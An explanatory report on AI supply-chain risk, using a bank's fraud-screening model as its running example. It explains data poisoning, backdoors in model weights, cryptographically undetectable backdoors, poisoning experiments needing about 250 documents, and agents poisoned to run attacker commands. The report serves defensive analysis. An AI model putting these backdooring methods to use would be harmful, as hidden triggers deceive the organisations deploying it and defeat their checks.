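# Does AI amplify supply-chain vulnerabilities, and can its decisions be trusted when a supplier is compromised?

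## What an AI system depends on, and what it means to say that AI amplifies supply-chain risk

An AI supply chain is everything from which an organisation builds and runs an AI system: data, models, software, hardware, infrastructure and services, together with the people behind them. Few organisations now make all of these themselves. Hopkins, Cen and colleagues (2025), in *AI Supply Chains*, trace the change over about two decades. Researchers began to share datasets and to pay outside services for labelling, and they learned to adapt models that others had trained. After 2022, general-purpose models such as OpenAI's GPT let businesses that could never have trained a large model build products on top of one. (The use of AI to manage stock and deliveries, "AI in supply chains", is a different subject.)

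Supply-chain attacks are older than AI. A supply chain is the system of organisations, people, activities and resources that brings a product to its user. MITRE's catalogue of attack techniques defines *Supply Chain Compromise* as manipulating a product, or the means of delivering it, before the final consumer receives it. The definition of *supply chain attack* in the glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) covers any point in a system's life, and suppliers inside the target organisation as well as outside it. In the best-known case, from 2020, intruders broke into SolarWinds, whose software many governments and corporations ran, and hid malicious code in an update, according to *Securing the AI Supply Chain* (2026), a white paper by the British firm Plexal and Oxford University's Global Cyber Security Capacity Centre (GCSCC). About 18,000 organisations downloaded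 the update. It was digitally signed and came from SolarWinds' own build system, so the victims, according to CyberDefenders' *What Is Supply Chain Security?*, had no vulnerability of their own to patch.

A supplier is compromised when someone unauthorised, or the supplier itself acting in bad faith, can read or alter what the supplier delivers. Stealing a copy of a model breaks its secrecy, while tampering with the model breaks its integrity, the property that nobody has improperly altered a part or an output. Trustworthy decisions depend mainly on integrity, although a fraudster can also practise on a stolen copy.

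### The suppliers behind one bank's payment screening

Suppose a bank buys a model to screen payments. The system scores each transfer, and the bank releases the payment, holds it or passes it to an analyst. In guidance updated in March 2026, the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) and agencies from seven other countries name six classes of component in such a system: data, models, software, infrastructure, hardware and third-party services.

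The training data are past payments with labels such as "fraud" and "legitimate". Some came from the bank and some from a data broker, and contractors did part of the labelling. Anyone who supplied or labelled the data could carry out data poisoning, which means inserting altered material to change the model's behaviour. The agencies warn that poisoning can be hard to detect in large and complex datasets, especially when the data are already bad at the source.

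The vendor, in turn, downloaded a general model from a model hub, a public site such as Hugging Face that distributes models and datasets, and fine-tuned it, or trained it further, on payments. The download consisted mostly of weights, the learned numbers that determine a model's behaviour. Somebody upstream may have put a backdoor in the weights, meaning hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen feature, called the trigger. In a payment, the trigger could be a phrase in the reference field.

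Training and running the model takes software, much of it open source, such as the machine-learning framework PyTorch. Each library is a dependency, a part that the system needs and the bank does not control. Most libraries have dependencies of their own, which engineers call transitive dependencies. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (Cesarano and Monperrus, 2026) traced one representative set of 48 projects to 11,508 transitive packages. All this software runs on rented cloud machines (infrastructure) with specialised processors (hardware). The agencies discuss infrastructure and hardware together and judge that most of the risks mirror those of conventional systems, though the drivers and firmware of AI accelerators give attackers additional ways to attack. The vendor might also rely on third-party services, such as an outside firm that matches customers' names against sanctions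 lists and another company that hosts the system. A bank that buys the system as a hosted service may see none of these layers.

These classes describe what a system consists of better than how it runs. Plexal and GCSCC use five layers, with separate layers for deployment and for connections to users and other systems. A deployed model's operating environment includes its instructions and templates, the documents it retrieves, the tools it can call and the software that runs it. At the bank, someone who removes a name from the sanctions list changes the decision without changing the model's weights.

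In this report, a supplier is any outside party that makes, hosts, changes or maintains one of the system's parts. This is broader than NIST's definition, which covers only parties that have an agreement with the buyer or an integrator. Most of the people in this chain have no contract with the bank, but a volunteer who maintains a library can do as much damage as the vendor can.

### Parts that people can read and parts that they cannot

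Cesarano and Monperrus also distinguish between symbolic and trained artefacts. Training scripts, configuration files, container images (programs packaged with what they need to run) and prompt templates are symbolic. A person or program wrote out their logic, and an engineer can work out their behaviour by inspecting them or can regenerate them from source. Weights are trained artefacts, as are fine-tuned, merged or compressed versions of them. Their behaviour comes from the data, the course of training and partly chance, and inspection alone does not reveal it.

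When the vendor sends the bank a new release, the bank's engineers can compare any changed script with the old version and ask what each changed line is for. They can also subtract the old weights from the new ones, since both are lists of numbers, but the result is millions of small differences with no indication of which ones, if any, affect a payment.

A model's origins are as hard to recover as its behaviour. Hopkins and colleagues contrast modular products, whose components can be separated again like Lego bricks, with AI components, which mix "like a blended soup". They formally define a supply chain as a graph whose nodes are models and datasets, where an operation such as fine-tuning produces each node from its parents. The mixing is non-modular when two different sets of operations produce final models with the same behaviour, because the behaviour then does not reveal how the model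 was made. If the bank's model becomes lenient towards one kind of transfer, nobody can tell from the model whether the broker's records or the base model caused it.

This distinction is less sharp in practice. No bank reads all the source code it runs, and SolarWinds' customers did not find malicious code that was, in principle, open to analysis. Prompt templates count as symbolic, but they affect decisions through a trained model. The remaining difference is in what inspection could achieve. Someone with the source code, time and skill can usually establish what a program does, but the same effort spent reading a model's weights does not establish what the model does.

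### What "amplify" can mean

The claim that AI amplifies supply-chain risk may mean that an AI system has more points of attack. The bank's old rule-based program already had a vendor, libraries and servers. The learned model adds a data broker, labellers, the publisher of the base model, a hub and the makers of the accelerators. Counting an AI system's components tests this claim only if someone also counts the components of the system it replaced. The package count from Cesarano and Monperrus has no such comparison, and large conventional systems have long dependency lists too.

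They may instead mean that an attacker has more to gain at each point. The agencies argue that AI systems are attractive targets because they commonly collect and keep large amounts of data, often personal or sensitive. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) applies the same reasoning to central model repositories, from which a malicious model can reach many downstream systems. The gain is even clearer at the bank, where whoever controls the screening decides which payments go through. The relevant evidence is what attackers choose to break into and what they do once inside, not the length of a dependency list.

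Or they may mean that the consequences are wider or harder to see. Cesarano and Monperrus show how shared build systems can widen them. A single automated pipeline may build container images, publish packages, export models and deploy configurations, so one intrusion reaches all of them. Hopkins and colleagues add that control over an AI product is dispersed among firms. An upstream provider can make a change that a downstream firm cannot reverse by altering its own part of the product, and the downstream firm's only remedy is then to switch suppliers.

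An AI system's dependencies can also be hard to see. Cesarano and Monperrus observe that ordinary software tends to fail visibly, as when a mismatched library produces an error message that locates the fault. An AI system with a mismatched part often keeps running. If the vendor updates the model that searches the bank's sanctions index but forgets to rebuild the index, the searches return worse matches that still look plausible, while the dashboards for speed and error rates show nothing unusual. Hopkins and colleagues describe another problem, which they call hidden interactions. A firm typically knows its direct suppliers and perhaps their suppliers, but not the links beyond. The bank could buy models from two vendors to get a second opinion and never learn that both had fine-tuned the same base model.

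Evidence of amplification in this sense can come from simulations in which many firms rely on one supplier, or from incident reports that record how many organisations a fault reached and how long it went unnoticed. Here too, AI should be compared with ordinary software, which can also spread faults widely and silently, as the compromised SolarWinds update did when it reached thousands of networks.

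None of these claims requires AI to bring a new kind of weakness. Plexal and GCSCC report that further claim from the literature, where data poisoning and indirect prompt injection (instructions that an attacker hides in material the model will read) count among vulnerabilities that "differ in nature" from those of traditional software. AI can bring a new kind of weakness without amplifying risk, or amplify risk without bringing a new kind of weakness. The bank might replace a sprawling old system with a compact model from fewer suppliers and still acquire a backdoor that no code review could find. A thousand extra packages, on the other hand, may add only a thousand extra chances for an ordinary password theft. Establishing that a weakness is new would take a demonstration that someone can corrupt a system by a route with no counterpart in ordinary software, or a proof that a check which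 works on programs cannot work on models, rather than a count of suppliers or packages.

### Whether the old defences carry over

The Australian centre and its partner agencies hold that existing supply-chain security applies to AI and needs extending. They say that considerations for "any new software, system or dataset" still apply to AI components, and that organisations should revise their risk management to cover the new risks, some of which they call unique. This position fits hardware and infrastructure best, which the agencies would treat like any other integrated technology. It fits models less well, because the signatures and checksums that the agencies recommend for both data and models cannot, as they note, reveal changes made before publication. The position would gain support if most incidents involved stolen credentials, malicious packages and careless vendors, because security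 teams already have controls for all of those.

*Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem* (Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues, 2025) draws a closer analogy, between a model and a software package. In this analogy, the training data correspond roughly to some of the package's dependencies, the training code to its source code, the training run to the build, and the finished model to the file that users install. Known attacks on packages therefore have counterparts for models. Users currently have to take the publisher's description of a model at face value, and they have little assurance that the file on the hub is the one the publisher meant to release.

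They propose signing models with Sigstore, which developers already use for open-source software. The publisher logs in through an identity provider such as Google or Microsoft, receives a certificate valid for about ten minutes, signs a hash of the model's files (a short fingerprint that changes if the files change) and records the signature in a public, append-only log. Users can confirm that they have the same version as everyone else, and a publisher who watches the log can spot signatures it never made. Meiklejohn and colleagues accept that this detects tampering after the fact but does not prevent it, since much of the trouble comes from stolen credentials and lookalike names, which no technical measure has yet stopped.

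They address the objections that other problems are more urgent, that the tools are still too unstable, and that any workable scheme would add too much overhead. They answer the last objection by reporting that hashing and signing the largest open model they tried, about 2.3 terabytes of files, took about 32 minutes on the most powerful of their three machines. Hashing took all but about half a second of that time.

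Google (2023) urged model makers to adopt Sigstore and SLSA, a framework that grades how well a producer protects its build process. Later papers also compare models to software packages. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (2026) describes model registries as increasingly similar to software package ecosystems, with more than two million models on Hugging Face alone. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) states that the kinds of compromise seen in software dependencies "transfer directly to models". It also reports that NVIDIA signs the models in its catalogue, but that signature checks must still be enforced manually when a customer downloads one.

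Meiklejohn and colleagues acknowledge that a signature gives "no information about what a model actually does or how it was produced". The missing information includes provenance, a verifiable record of where a component came from and what people did to it. They propose that trainers publish a cryptographic commitment to their training data, which would let a trainer later prove whether a given record was in the set without revealing the rest. The commitment alone does not show that the trainer actually used that data, a problem they leave to future work. Attacks in which somebody swaps a model's files at the hub would support their case for signatures most directly, because a signature exposes such a swap.

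Cesarano and Monperrus take the opposite view, writing that the integrity mechanisms of traditional software "do not transfer to AI". Their main argument concerns reproducible builds, in which an independent party rebuilds a program from its source code and build environment and should get the same file bit for bit. If the hashes differ, something is wrong with one of the copies. Training a model is not normally reproducible in this way, because computers round their arithmetic, so (a + b) + c and a + (b + c) can differ in the last digit. Processors working in parallel do not always add in the same order, and the discrepancies compound over millions of steps. Two honest runs of the same procedure therefore produce different weights, so a hash mismatch does not prove that anything is wrong. An attacker who controls the vendor's training machines can deliver a backdoored model with a complete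 set of valid signatures.

This contradicts the agencies, which list reproducible builds with a checksum among their measures for models. Repeated training runs of a small model can produce identical results if the settings and hardware are fixed, so the objection applies most strongly to large models.

Cesarano and Monperrus also find that version numbers do not record which search index or prompt a given model needs, and that monitoring does not identify which part caused a change in behaviour. An AI bill of materials, an inventory of the datasets, models and software inside a system, lists the parts but not how they are connected.

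Their conclusion is narrower than its wording suggests, because they accept that ordinary hash checks still work for symbolic artefacts and for deterministic steps such as preprocessing, and would reserve special treatment for the training run. Conventional software can also be signed and malicious, as it was in the SolarWinds attack. The difference is that an outsider with a program's source can rebuild it and compare the result. Meiklejohn and colleagues would not dispute that a signature gives no information about training, so the disagreement is about how much of the danger arises before anyone signs. Relevant evidence includes proofs about what a buyer can check and experiments that plant a backdoor and measure whether tests find it, but not figures on how many publishers sign their models.

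### Trusting a decision

Trusting one of the bank's screening decisions means relying on it given what the bank knows about the state of its suppliers. This is different from believing that the model is accurate. Cesarano and Monperrus cite work by Gu and colleagues in which a maliciously trained model passed standard validation but still misbehaved on inputs the attacker chose. Such a model could be right about almost every payment the bank tests. A supplier can also be compromised without making the decisions worse. For example, an intruder at the data broker may copy customer records without altering them, which leaves the screening as good as it was before.

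Suppose the bank learns that for six weeks an outsider could upload files in the name of the base model's publisher. The system's past decisions haven't changed, but the bank now has less reason to rely on them. How much less depends on when the vendor downloaded its copy, whether fine-tuning would have removed anything planted in it, whether anyone reviews payments after the system releases them, and how much money a wrong release would lose. The bank needs less evidence that the system is sound to rely on it for a £40 transfer than for a £4 million one.

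With good provenance records, the bank could answer the question about the download. Experiments can test whether fine-tuning removes a backdoor and whether analysts notice bad advice, but they measure rates across many models and many people, while the bank has to decide whether to leave one particular model running on Wednesday.

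## What mathematics says about checking a supplier's model

In his Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984), Unix co-creator Ken Thompson made the best-known argument about trusting a supplier's work. It concerns a compiler, the program that turns the source code people write into the binary file a machine runs. The C compiler was itself written in C, so its maintainers needed the existing compiler to produce each new version.

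Thompson altered the compiler so that, whenever someone compiled Unix's login program, the result would also accept a password he knew. Anyone reading the compiler's source would have spotted this, so he added a second alteration that inserted both alterations into the new copy whenever someone compiled the compiler. He compiled this version once, installed the binary as the official compiler and deleted both alterations from the source. From then on, anyone who compiled the compiler's clean source got a corrupted compiler, which produced a corrupted login program.

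A programmer could read every line of both programs and find nothing wrong. Thompson added that he could have picked an assembler, a loader or hardware microcode, and that such flaws become harder to detect at lower levels. He concluded, "You can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself." Nobody can follow that rule, since the bank would have to write its own compiler and make its own chips. Compilers at least have a remedy. *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (Wheeler, 2009) proposes using a second, different compiler as a cross-check.

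In the bank's payment model, the training run plays the role of Thompson's compiler. Clean data and a clean script don't protect against a tampered training machine. Even if you check what a supplier shows you, you still have to trust the process that turned it into the product and the people who ran that process.

### The arithmetic of many suppliers

Since the bank cannot make everything itself, it matters how many outsiders it relies on. Suppose there are n suppliers, and attackers compromise each one in a given year with probability p, independently of the rest. One supplier gets through the year untouched with probability 1 − p, and all of them do with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one compromise is therefore

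1 − (1 − p)^n.

If each supplier's chance p of being compromised in a given year is 0.5%, a figure chosen only for illustration, then with 20 suppliers the bank has a chance of 1 − 0.995^20, or about 9.5%, that at least one is compromised this year. With 60 suppliers the chance is about 26%, even though each supplier would on average go 200 years between compromises.

The result depends heavily on what counts as a supplier. If each of the 11,508 packages that Cesarano and Monperrus traced had its own 0.5% risk, at least one compromise every year would be practically certain. But many packages share maintainers, and there is no reason to give a small, dormant library the same p as a busy model hub.

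Real suppliers are not independent either. They rent the same clouds, use the same libraries and publish through the same hubs, so one intrusion can reach many of them. Suppose half of each supplier's 0.5% risk came from a single host that all 60 used. The chance of at least one compromise would fall from 26% to about 14%, but there would now be a 0.25% chance of losing all 60 together, which under independence is too small to bother writing down. (Simulations of such shared failures come later.)

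Most compromises also don't affect the screening decision. Some intruders only copy records, some tamper with a library that the payment system never calls, and others want only the supplier's computing power or passwords. If a fraction q of compromises alters a screening decision, the formula becomes 1 − (1 − pq)^n. With q at 5%, again an invented figure, the probability for 60 suppliers falls from 26% to about 1.5%.

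A buyer has little influence over p but can try to reduce q by inspecting what the supplier delivers. Inspection sometimes works for conventional software and data, but there is a proof that it can fail completely for models.

### A backdoor that no efficient test can find

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) also uses a bank as its example. The bank hires an outside company, Snoogle, to train a model that approves or refuses loans. The bank tests the model on held-out applications and finds it accurate. But Snoogle has kept a secret key that lets it get any application approved by making a tiny change, such as altering the last digits of the requested amount. Snoogle sells this as a "profile-cleaning" service. At the bank in our example, the customers would be fraudsters who want their transfers released.

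Formally, the attacker has two procedures. The first trains a model and outputs it with a backdoor key. The second takes any input and the key, and returns a nearby input on which the model gives the opposite answer. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient tester can distinguish models made this way from models made by the honest training procedure. "Efficient" means that the tester's running time grows no faster than some polynomial in n, a security parameter comparable to the length of a cryptographic key. "Cannot distinguish" means that the tester's chance of answering "backdoored" differs between the two cases by an amount that shrinks faster than one over any polynomial in n. The backdoored model must therefore be about as accurate as the honest one, because otherwise a tester could distinguish them by measuring accuracy.

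How much this protects the attacker depends on what the tester is allowed to inspect. Goldwasser and colleagues prove one result for testers who can only submit inputs and read the answers, like the bank when it buys a hosted service, and another for testers who have all the weights.

The first result uses digital signatures. The holder of a private key can sign a message, anyone with the matching public key can verify the signature, and nobody without the private key can feasibly forge one. The malicious trainer takes a finished model and adds a component that reads part of each input as a message and another part as a possible signature. If the signature is valid, the model gives whatever answer the message specifies; otherwise it answers as the original model would. To activate the backdoor, the attacker signs the input and writes the signature into some of its less conspicuous digits.

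The altered and original models differ only on inputs that carry a valid signature. To find such an input without the private key, a tester would have to forge a signature, so the bank cannot detect the difference with any feasible number of test payments. This proof applies to any model, however it was trained, whose inputs have room for a signature. It assumes only that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Nobody has proved that they do, but much of modern cryptography depends on the same assumption.

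The signature backdoor also has what Goldwasser and colleagues call non-replicability. Someone who collects doctored inputs, such as an analyst who intercepts fraudulent payments, cannot use them to make new ones.

A buyer who has the weights is better off, because this construction does not hide the verification component. An engineer who recognised it would know that the model was backdoored, although she still could not produce an input that triggered the backdoor. She could also extract the public key and search the bank's past payments for valid signatures. The paper shows that typical versions of the backdoor survive further training. It also shows how to rebuild any neural network, with one extra layer, so that gradient descent, the standard training method, leaves its weights unchanged. Fine-tuning would then fail to remove the backdoor, though a vendor who noticed that training had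 changed nothing would have good reason to investigate.

### When the buyer can see every weight

The second result covers a tester who has the complete model and the training data, but it applies to much simpler models. The main one uses random Fourier features, a method in which the model computes

h(x) = sign of Σ w_i · cos(2π(⟨g_i, x⟩ + b_i)).

Here x is the input, such as a payment written as a list of numbers. For each term i, the trainer draws the numbers in g_i and the offset b_i at random. The product ⟨g_i, x⟩ is computed by multiplying x by g_i entry by entry and adding up the results. Only the outer weights w_i come from the training data. The sign of the sum of the terms is the decision.

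An honest trainer draws each g_i from an ordinary bell-shaped distribution. The malicious trainer draws from one that looks the same but has a hidden periodic pattern along one secret direction. The key is a small vector that, when added to any input, shifts the argument of every cosine by about half a turn. This changes the sign of every cosine, which reverses the decision.

Finding the pattern without the key means solving a problem called Continuous Learning With Errors. Other researchers had shown that this problem is at least as hard as certain problems of finding short vectors in lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions). Cryptographers expect those lattice problems to resist even quantum computers, and build new encryption standards on them. Goldwasser and colleagues give a similar construction for networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, a common type of artificial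 neuron. Its security depends on the assumption that a different problem is hard.

A reproducible build would not be enough to expose this backdoor, because the attacker follows the prescribed algorithm on the prescribed data and tampers only with the random numbers. Even if the bank overcame the rounding problems that usually prevent two training runs from matching, rerunning the training with the vendor's random numbers would produce the same file, with the same hash and the same backdoor. For the rerun to be useful, the bank would have to supply the random numbers itself or obtain proof that they were honestly drawn.

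The weakness of this second backdoor is that anyone who has an original input and its doctored version can subtract one from the other to get the key and copy the backdoor. The paper describes the construction as a proof of concept. It leaves open whether such a backdoor can survive further training, and whether any backdoor can be both invisible in the weights and impossible to copy.

They summarise the result more broadly, writing that under standard assumptions "detecting backdoors in classifiers is impossible". The theorem supports this in full generality for a buyer who can only query the model. For a buyer with the weights, it covers two families of shallow networks built on random features, and modern language models belong to neither. This does not show that language models are safe. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, cites Draguns and colleagues,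 who wrote cryptographic functions directly into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind current language models. Draguns and colleagues claim that a defender with the weights cannot make the hidden behaviour appear, which is a weaker claim than saying the defender cannot tell that anything is there.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

It may be possible to remove a backdoor without detecting it. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024), which shares two authors with the earlier paper, compares this to washing your hands, which removes germs you cannot see and does no harm if there are none.

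The method goes back to work from the 1980s on correcting faulty programs. Suppose a program that adds numbers modulo n gives wrong answers on a random 15% of its inputs, and you need x + y. You pick a random number u, have the program compute x + u and y − u, and then have it add the two results, so that u cancels out. Each of the three calls uses random-looking inputs, on which the program is usually right, so the whole calculation fails at most about 45% of the time. Repeating this with fresh values of u and taking the most common answer makes the chance of error fall rapidly, even though you never learn which inputs the program gets wrong.

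To apply this to a purchased model, suppose that the true risk of a payment were a linear function of its features. The bank wants a score for a payment, x*, and suspects that the vendor has corrupted the model at that input. It picks two random inputs on a straight line through x*, each of which, taken alone, is equally likely to be any possible input. The model is accurate on nearly all inputs, so it is probably right about both. The bank extends the line through their scores to x* to estimate the score there. It repeats the procedure and takes the median of the estimates.

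An attacker can corrupt the model at x* and everywhere near it with little overall effect, because the bank rarely queries the model there. The same attack defeats randomised smoothing, in which the user averages the model's answers over small random changes to the input. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues had proposed a version of smoothing as a partial defence, and warned that an attacker who knew the size of the random changes could plan around the defence.

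For linear functions, the bank needs no labelled data of its own, and the number of queries does not grow with the number of features. Training a replacement would take a number of labelled examples at least proportional to the number of features. But extending the line magnifies errors, by a factor of up to 20 times the number of features in the theorem's bound. With 100 features, the final score is guaranteed to be accurate to within one point only if the purchased model is accurate to within 1/2000 of a point on nearly every input. The attacker can still put the score anywhere within that one-point margin. If the noise in the true labels is benign, a refined method reduces the magnification and stops her from pushing the average score up or down.

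Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues extend the approach to polynomial functions, with a much larger loss of precision. They also give a different method for a class of yes-or-no rules that includes small decision trees. In this method, the defender queries the model to find which combinations of features matter, then uses its own data to measure how much each combination matters. Any sufficiently accurate model leads to the same list of combinations, so the attacker's choice of model has practically no influence on the result.

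These guarantees hold under two conditions. First, the purchased model must be accurate on average, which the bank can check with a modest random sample. Second, the true relation between payments and fraud must have one of the simple forms above, over inputs spread evenly across the space, and the attacker must not control it. The paper treats this second condition as an assumption about nature, but real payments cluster heavily, and nobody has reason to think that fraud is linear. A bank whose data broker was compromised could not rely on its labelled samples either.

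Every cleaning method needs some assumption about structure in the data. If the correct answers follow no pattern, the defender learns no more from querying an accurate model than from ordinary labelled examples, so cleaning the model takes as much work as training a new one. The paper presents its results as preliminary evidence and leaves open whether broader families of real data have the structure its methods need. For now, the bank cannot rely on cleaning to make its payment model safe.

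### Backdoors that come in through the data

So far the attacker has been the trainer. A data broker or a labeller has less control, and Kaneko argues that they therefore cannot protect their backdoors with cryptography. He considers attacks in which the "verifier", the rule that decides whether an input is a trigger, influences training only through the labels of poisoned examples. Most published backdoor attacks on language models are of this kind.

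If the attacker labels a set of examples according to the secret rule, and training on them produces a model whose backdoor activates on new triggers but not on other inputs, then the training procedure has learned the rule from examples. A defender with equally many labelled examples can run the same procedure and obtain an equally good copy of the rule. If no efficient procedure can learn the rule, the attacker's own training run can't learn it either, and the backdoor won't work. Basing the rule on a secret key doesn't help the attacker, because the key can affect the weights only through the labels.

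Kaneko tested this on four instruction-tuned language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Llama, Mistral and Gemma families. In one experiment, the inputs were lists of 16 numbers between 0 and 1023, and the attacker used one of two secret rules to decide which lists were triggers. Under the easy rule, a list was a trigger if the number in one secret position was at least 512. Under the hard rule, the attacker multiplied each number by a secret weight, added the results, and divided the sum by 1024. The list was a trigger if the remainder was at least 512. The attacker and defender fine-tuned the same base model on the same number of examples. Kaneko then scored both on how well they separated new triggers from other inputs, where a score of 0.5 was no better than chance.

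With 10,000 triggers in the training data, the attacker scored between 0.86 and 0.94 on the easy rule and the defender between 0.85 and 0.93. On the hard rule, both scored between 0.48 and 0.51. The attacker's models had memorised much of their training data, scoring 0.82 to 0.87 on it, but learned nothing that carried over to new lists. With 16 numbers, the hard rule is too small to be cryptographically hard. It is hard for models trained by gradient descent, so the experiment illustrates the theorem for the usual way of training but does not test it against every efficient method.

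Kaneko repeated the comparison with three published attacks, whose triggers were a sentence structure, a writing style and a statistical pattern of words. The defender came within about 0.02 of the attacker each time (0.84 against 0.86, 0.80 against 0.79 and 0.88 against 0.90).

The main weakness for a buyer is the assumption that the defender already has a representative set of labelled triggers, which a bank that suspects nothing would not have. Kaneko acknowledges this and treats obtaining such examples as a separate problem from learning the rule from them. He tried one existing tool that searches a model for likely triggers. Its output was as good as true labels for rules that required one or two particular strings to appear together, but for rules with ten strings, most runs failed to recover the rule within 10,000 examples. He also states that his result concerns reconstructing the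 rule, not noticing that a backdoor exists or removing it.

Kaneko's theorem does not contradict the results of Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, because it does not cover attackers who edit the weights, choose the random numbers or design the training inputs around a secret key. The 2022 constructions use the first two of these methods. Which theorem applies to the bank depends on who was compromised. If the data broker or the labelling contractors were compromised and could only mislabel records, the backdoor has no cryptographic protection. It may have such protection if the compromised party was the vendor, the publisher of the base model or whoever ran the training machines.

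### What a buyer may infer

A proof that some backdoors cannot be found does not show how common they are, and it is no reason to think a supplier is more likely to be dishonest. Most attackers may not use cryptography if cruder methods already get past the buyer's tests. The proofs also describe what happens as keys grow long, and they rest on assumptions that are widely believed but unproven.

The bank can calculate how much a passed test should lower its estimate of the risk. Suppose it puts the chance that the vendor's model is backdoored at 1%, with 0.8% for backdoors its tests could find and 0.2% for those they could not. The tests catch 90% of the findable backdoors and never flag a clean model. If the model passes, the chance of a backdoor falls from 1% to about 0.28%. Further testing can lower it to about 0.2% at best, because a model with an undetectable backdoor passes every test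 that a clean model would.

These numbers are invented, and no theorem provides the real ones. The 0.2% is a judgement about who could write to the weights, who chose the random numbers, and what they stood to gain. The bank can revise it by learning more about how the model was made, but not by running more test payments. It can also make the figure matter less by having someone else check the £4 million transfers.

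## Experiments on corrupting a model through its data, its weights or the files around it

The proofs about undetectable backdoors describe what a supplier with a secret key could do in principle. In the experiments, researchers acted as the dishonest supplier, usually with much cruder methods, and measured how often the corrupted model did what they wanted.

At the bank, the data broker and the labelling contractors control the payment records, and anyone who writes on the public web may contribute to the text the base model was first trained on. The publisher, the vendor and whoever compresses or repackages the model for the hub can alter its weights. The templates, settings and retrieved documents come from the vendor, the hosting company and the firm that supplies the sanctions list.

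### 250 documents

During pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns from an enormous quantity of mostly public text. In earlier experiments, researchers assumed that an attacker controlled a fixed share of that text, such as 0.1%. Under that assumption, larger models are better protected because they train on more text, so the attacker would have to write more to control the same share.

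Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested the assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* by training models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. The standard dataset for each model had about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter. They also trained the two smallest models on half and on double that amount, so the datasets ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents randomly through each dataset and trained every combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

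The implanted behaviour was to produce gibberish when a trigger phrase appeared and to write normally otherwise. Souly and colleagues measured success by the rise in perplexity, a score for how unpredictable a text is. A rise of more than 50 meant noticeably garbled text. With 250 poisoned documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size, but 100 documents were not enough.

The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens each, so it is easy to work out what the older assumption would have required:

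| Parameters | Standard dataset (tokens) | Documents needed for a 0.1% share | Share made up by 250 documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | about 7,100 | 0.0035% |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | about 24,000 | 0.0011% |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | about 83,000 | 0.0003% |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | about 155,000 | 0.00016% |

An attacker who needs to poison a fixed share of the training data has to write almost 22 times as much for the largest model as for the smallest, while one who needs a fixed number of documents writes the same 250 for both.

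The reason the extra clean text did so little to dilute the poison is not settled. Souly and colleagues point out that larger models learn from fewer examples, which may offset the dilution. Another probable reason is that clean text hardly ever contains the trigger, so training on it does little to undo the model's learned response to the trigger. When poison has no trigger, its share of the training text does affect the model's general quality. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, corrupted a fraction ε of the training text and measured how much worse the model became at predicting clean text. The damage grew roughly as C·ε^a, where C and a depend on the model's size and how long it has trained.

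Souly and colleagues also resumed training an existing 6.9-billion-parameter model to test a different behaviour, switching from English to German. The number of poisoned examples again determined the outcome. They found the same in fine-tuning, which is closer to what the bank's vendor does. When they fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo to switch languages, between 50 and 90 poisoned examples brought the success rate above 80%, whether the whole dataset had 1,000 examples or 100,000. The required number is near-constant. In the formulas they fitted to the fine-tuning results, it grows with the logarithm of the logarithm of the dataset's size, so a hundredfold increase in the dataset adds three to five poisoned examples.

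The experiments did not test whether such a backdoor survives the realistic later training that turns a raw model into an assistant, whether more complicated behaviours need more documents, or which defences work. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) adds that the largest model in the study was much smaller than today's leading ones, and that producing gibberish is very different from stealing data.

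### Harder behaviours and later training

A year later, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tried a much more harmful behaviour in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They used poisoned pretraining text to make agents, which are models whose output a computer executes as commands, fetch and run a program of the attacker's choosing. They trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, then trained them further in three stages on clean data.

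With 0.1% of the text poisoned, the largest model issued the malicious command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of test prompts. The single-attempt rate was about 51%. The trigger in these tests was ordinary text that a victim's own requests might contain. When the trigger was a rare string that the attacker has to place in front of the agent, the 32-attempt rate fell to 10.5%.

That 0.1% amounts to about 500,000 documents. Hu and colleagues also tried far smaller doses with the rare string. With 2,500 poisoned documents, ten times the 250 that Souly and colleagues needed, the agent issued the command on 1.4% of prompts. With twenty times as many, it did so on 0.8%, so at this level the numbers are mostly noise from single training runs. The figure of 250 therefore does not apply to every behaviour. The experiment cannot show whether the number needed for this behaviour stays constant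 as datasets grow, because every model trained on the same amount of text.

Larger models were more vulnerable. The 32-attempt figure for the ordinary trigger was 13% for the smallest model, 52% for the middle one and 93% for the largest, although repeated runs of the middle model ranged from 24% to 84%.

The backdoor also survived. In the largest model the figure was 92.0% after fine-tuning on example answers, 91.3% after training on preferences between answers, and 92.7% after reinforcement learning on command-line tasks. Other experiments found the opposite:

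- Souly and colleagues trained their German-switching models to answer German questions in English. A hundred such examples cut the backdoor's success in GPT-3.5 Turbo to below 30%, and similar training brought it close to zero in the 6.9-billion-parameter model.
- *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports that clean preference training deactivated a backdoor that poisoned fine-tuning had planted.
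- Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, used poisoned text to make models favour one company over a competitor. Their 1.3-billion-parameter model preferred the favoured company in 71.5% of comparisons, against 52.5% for a clean model. After clean fine-tuning the gap shrank to 54.0% against 51.3%, and the larger models kept less of the effect than the smaller ones did.

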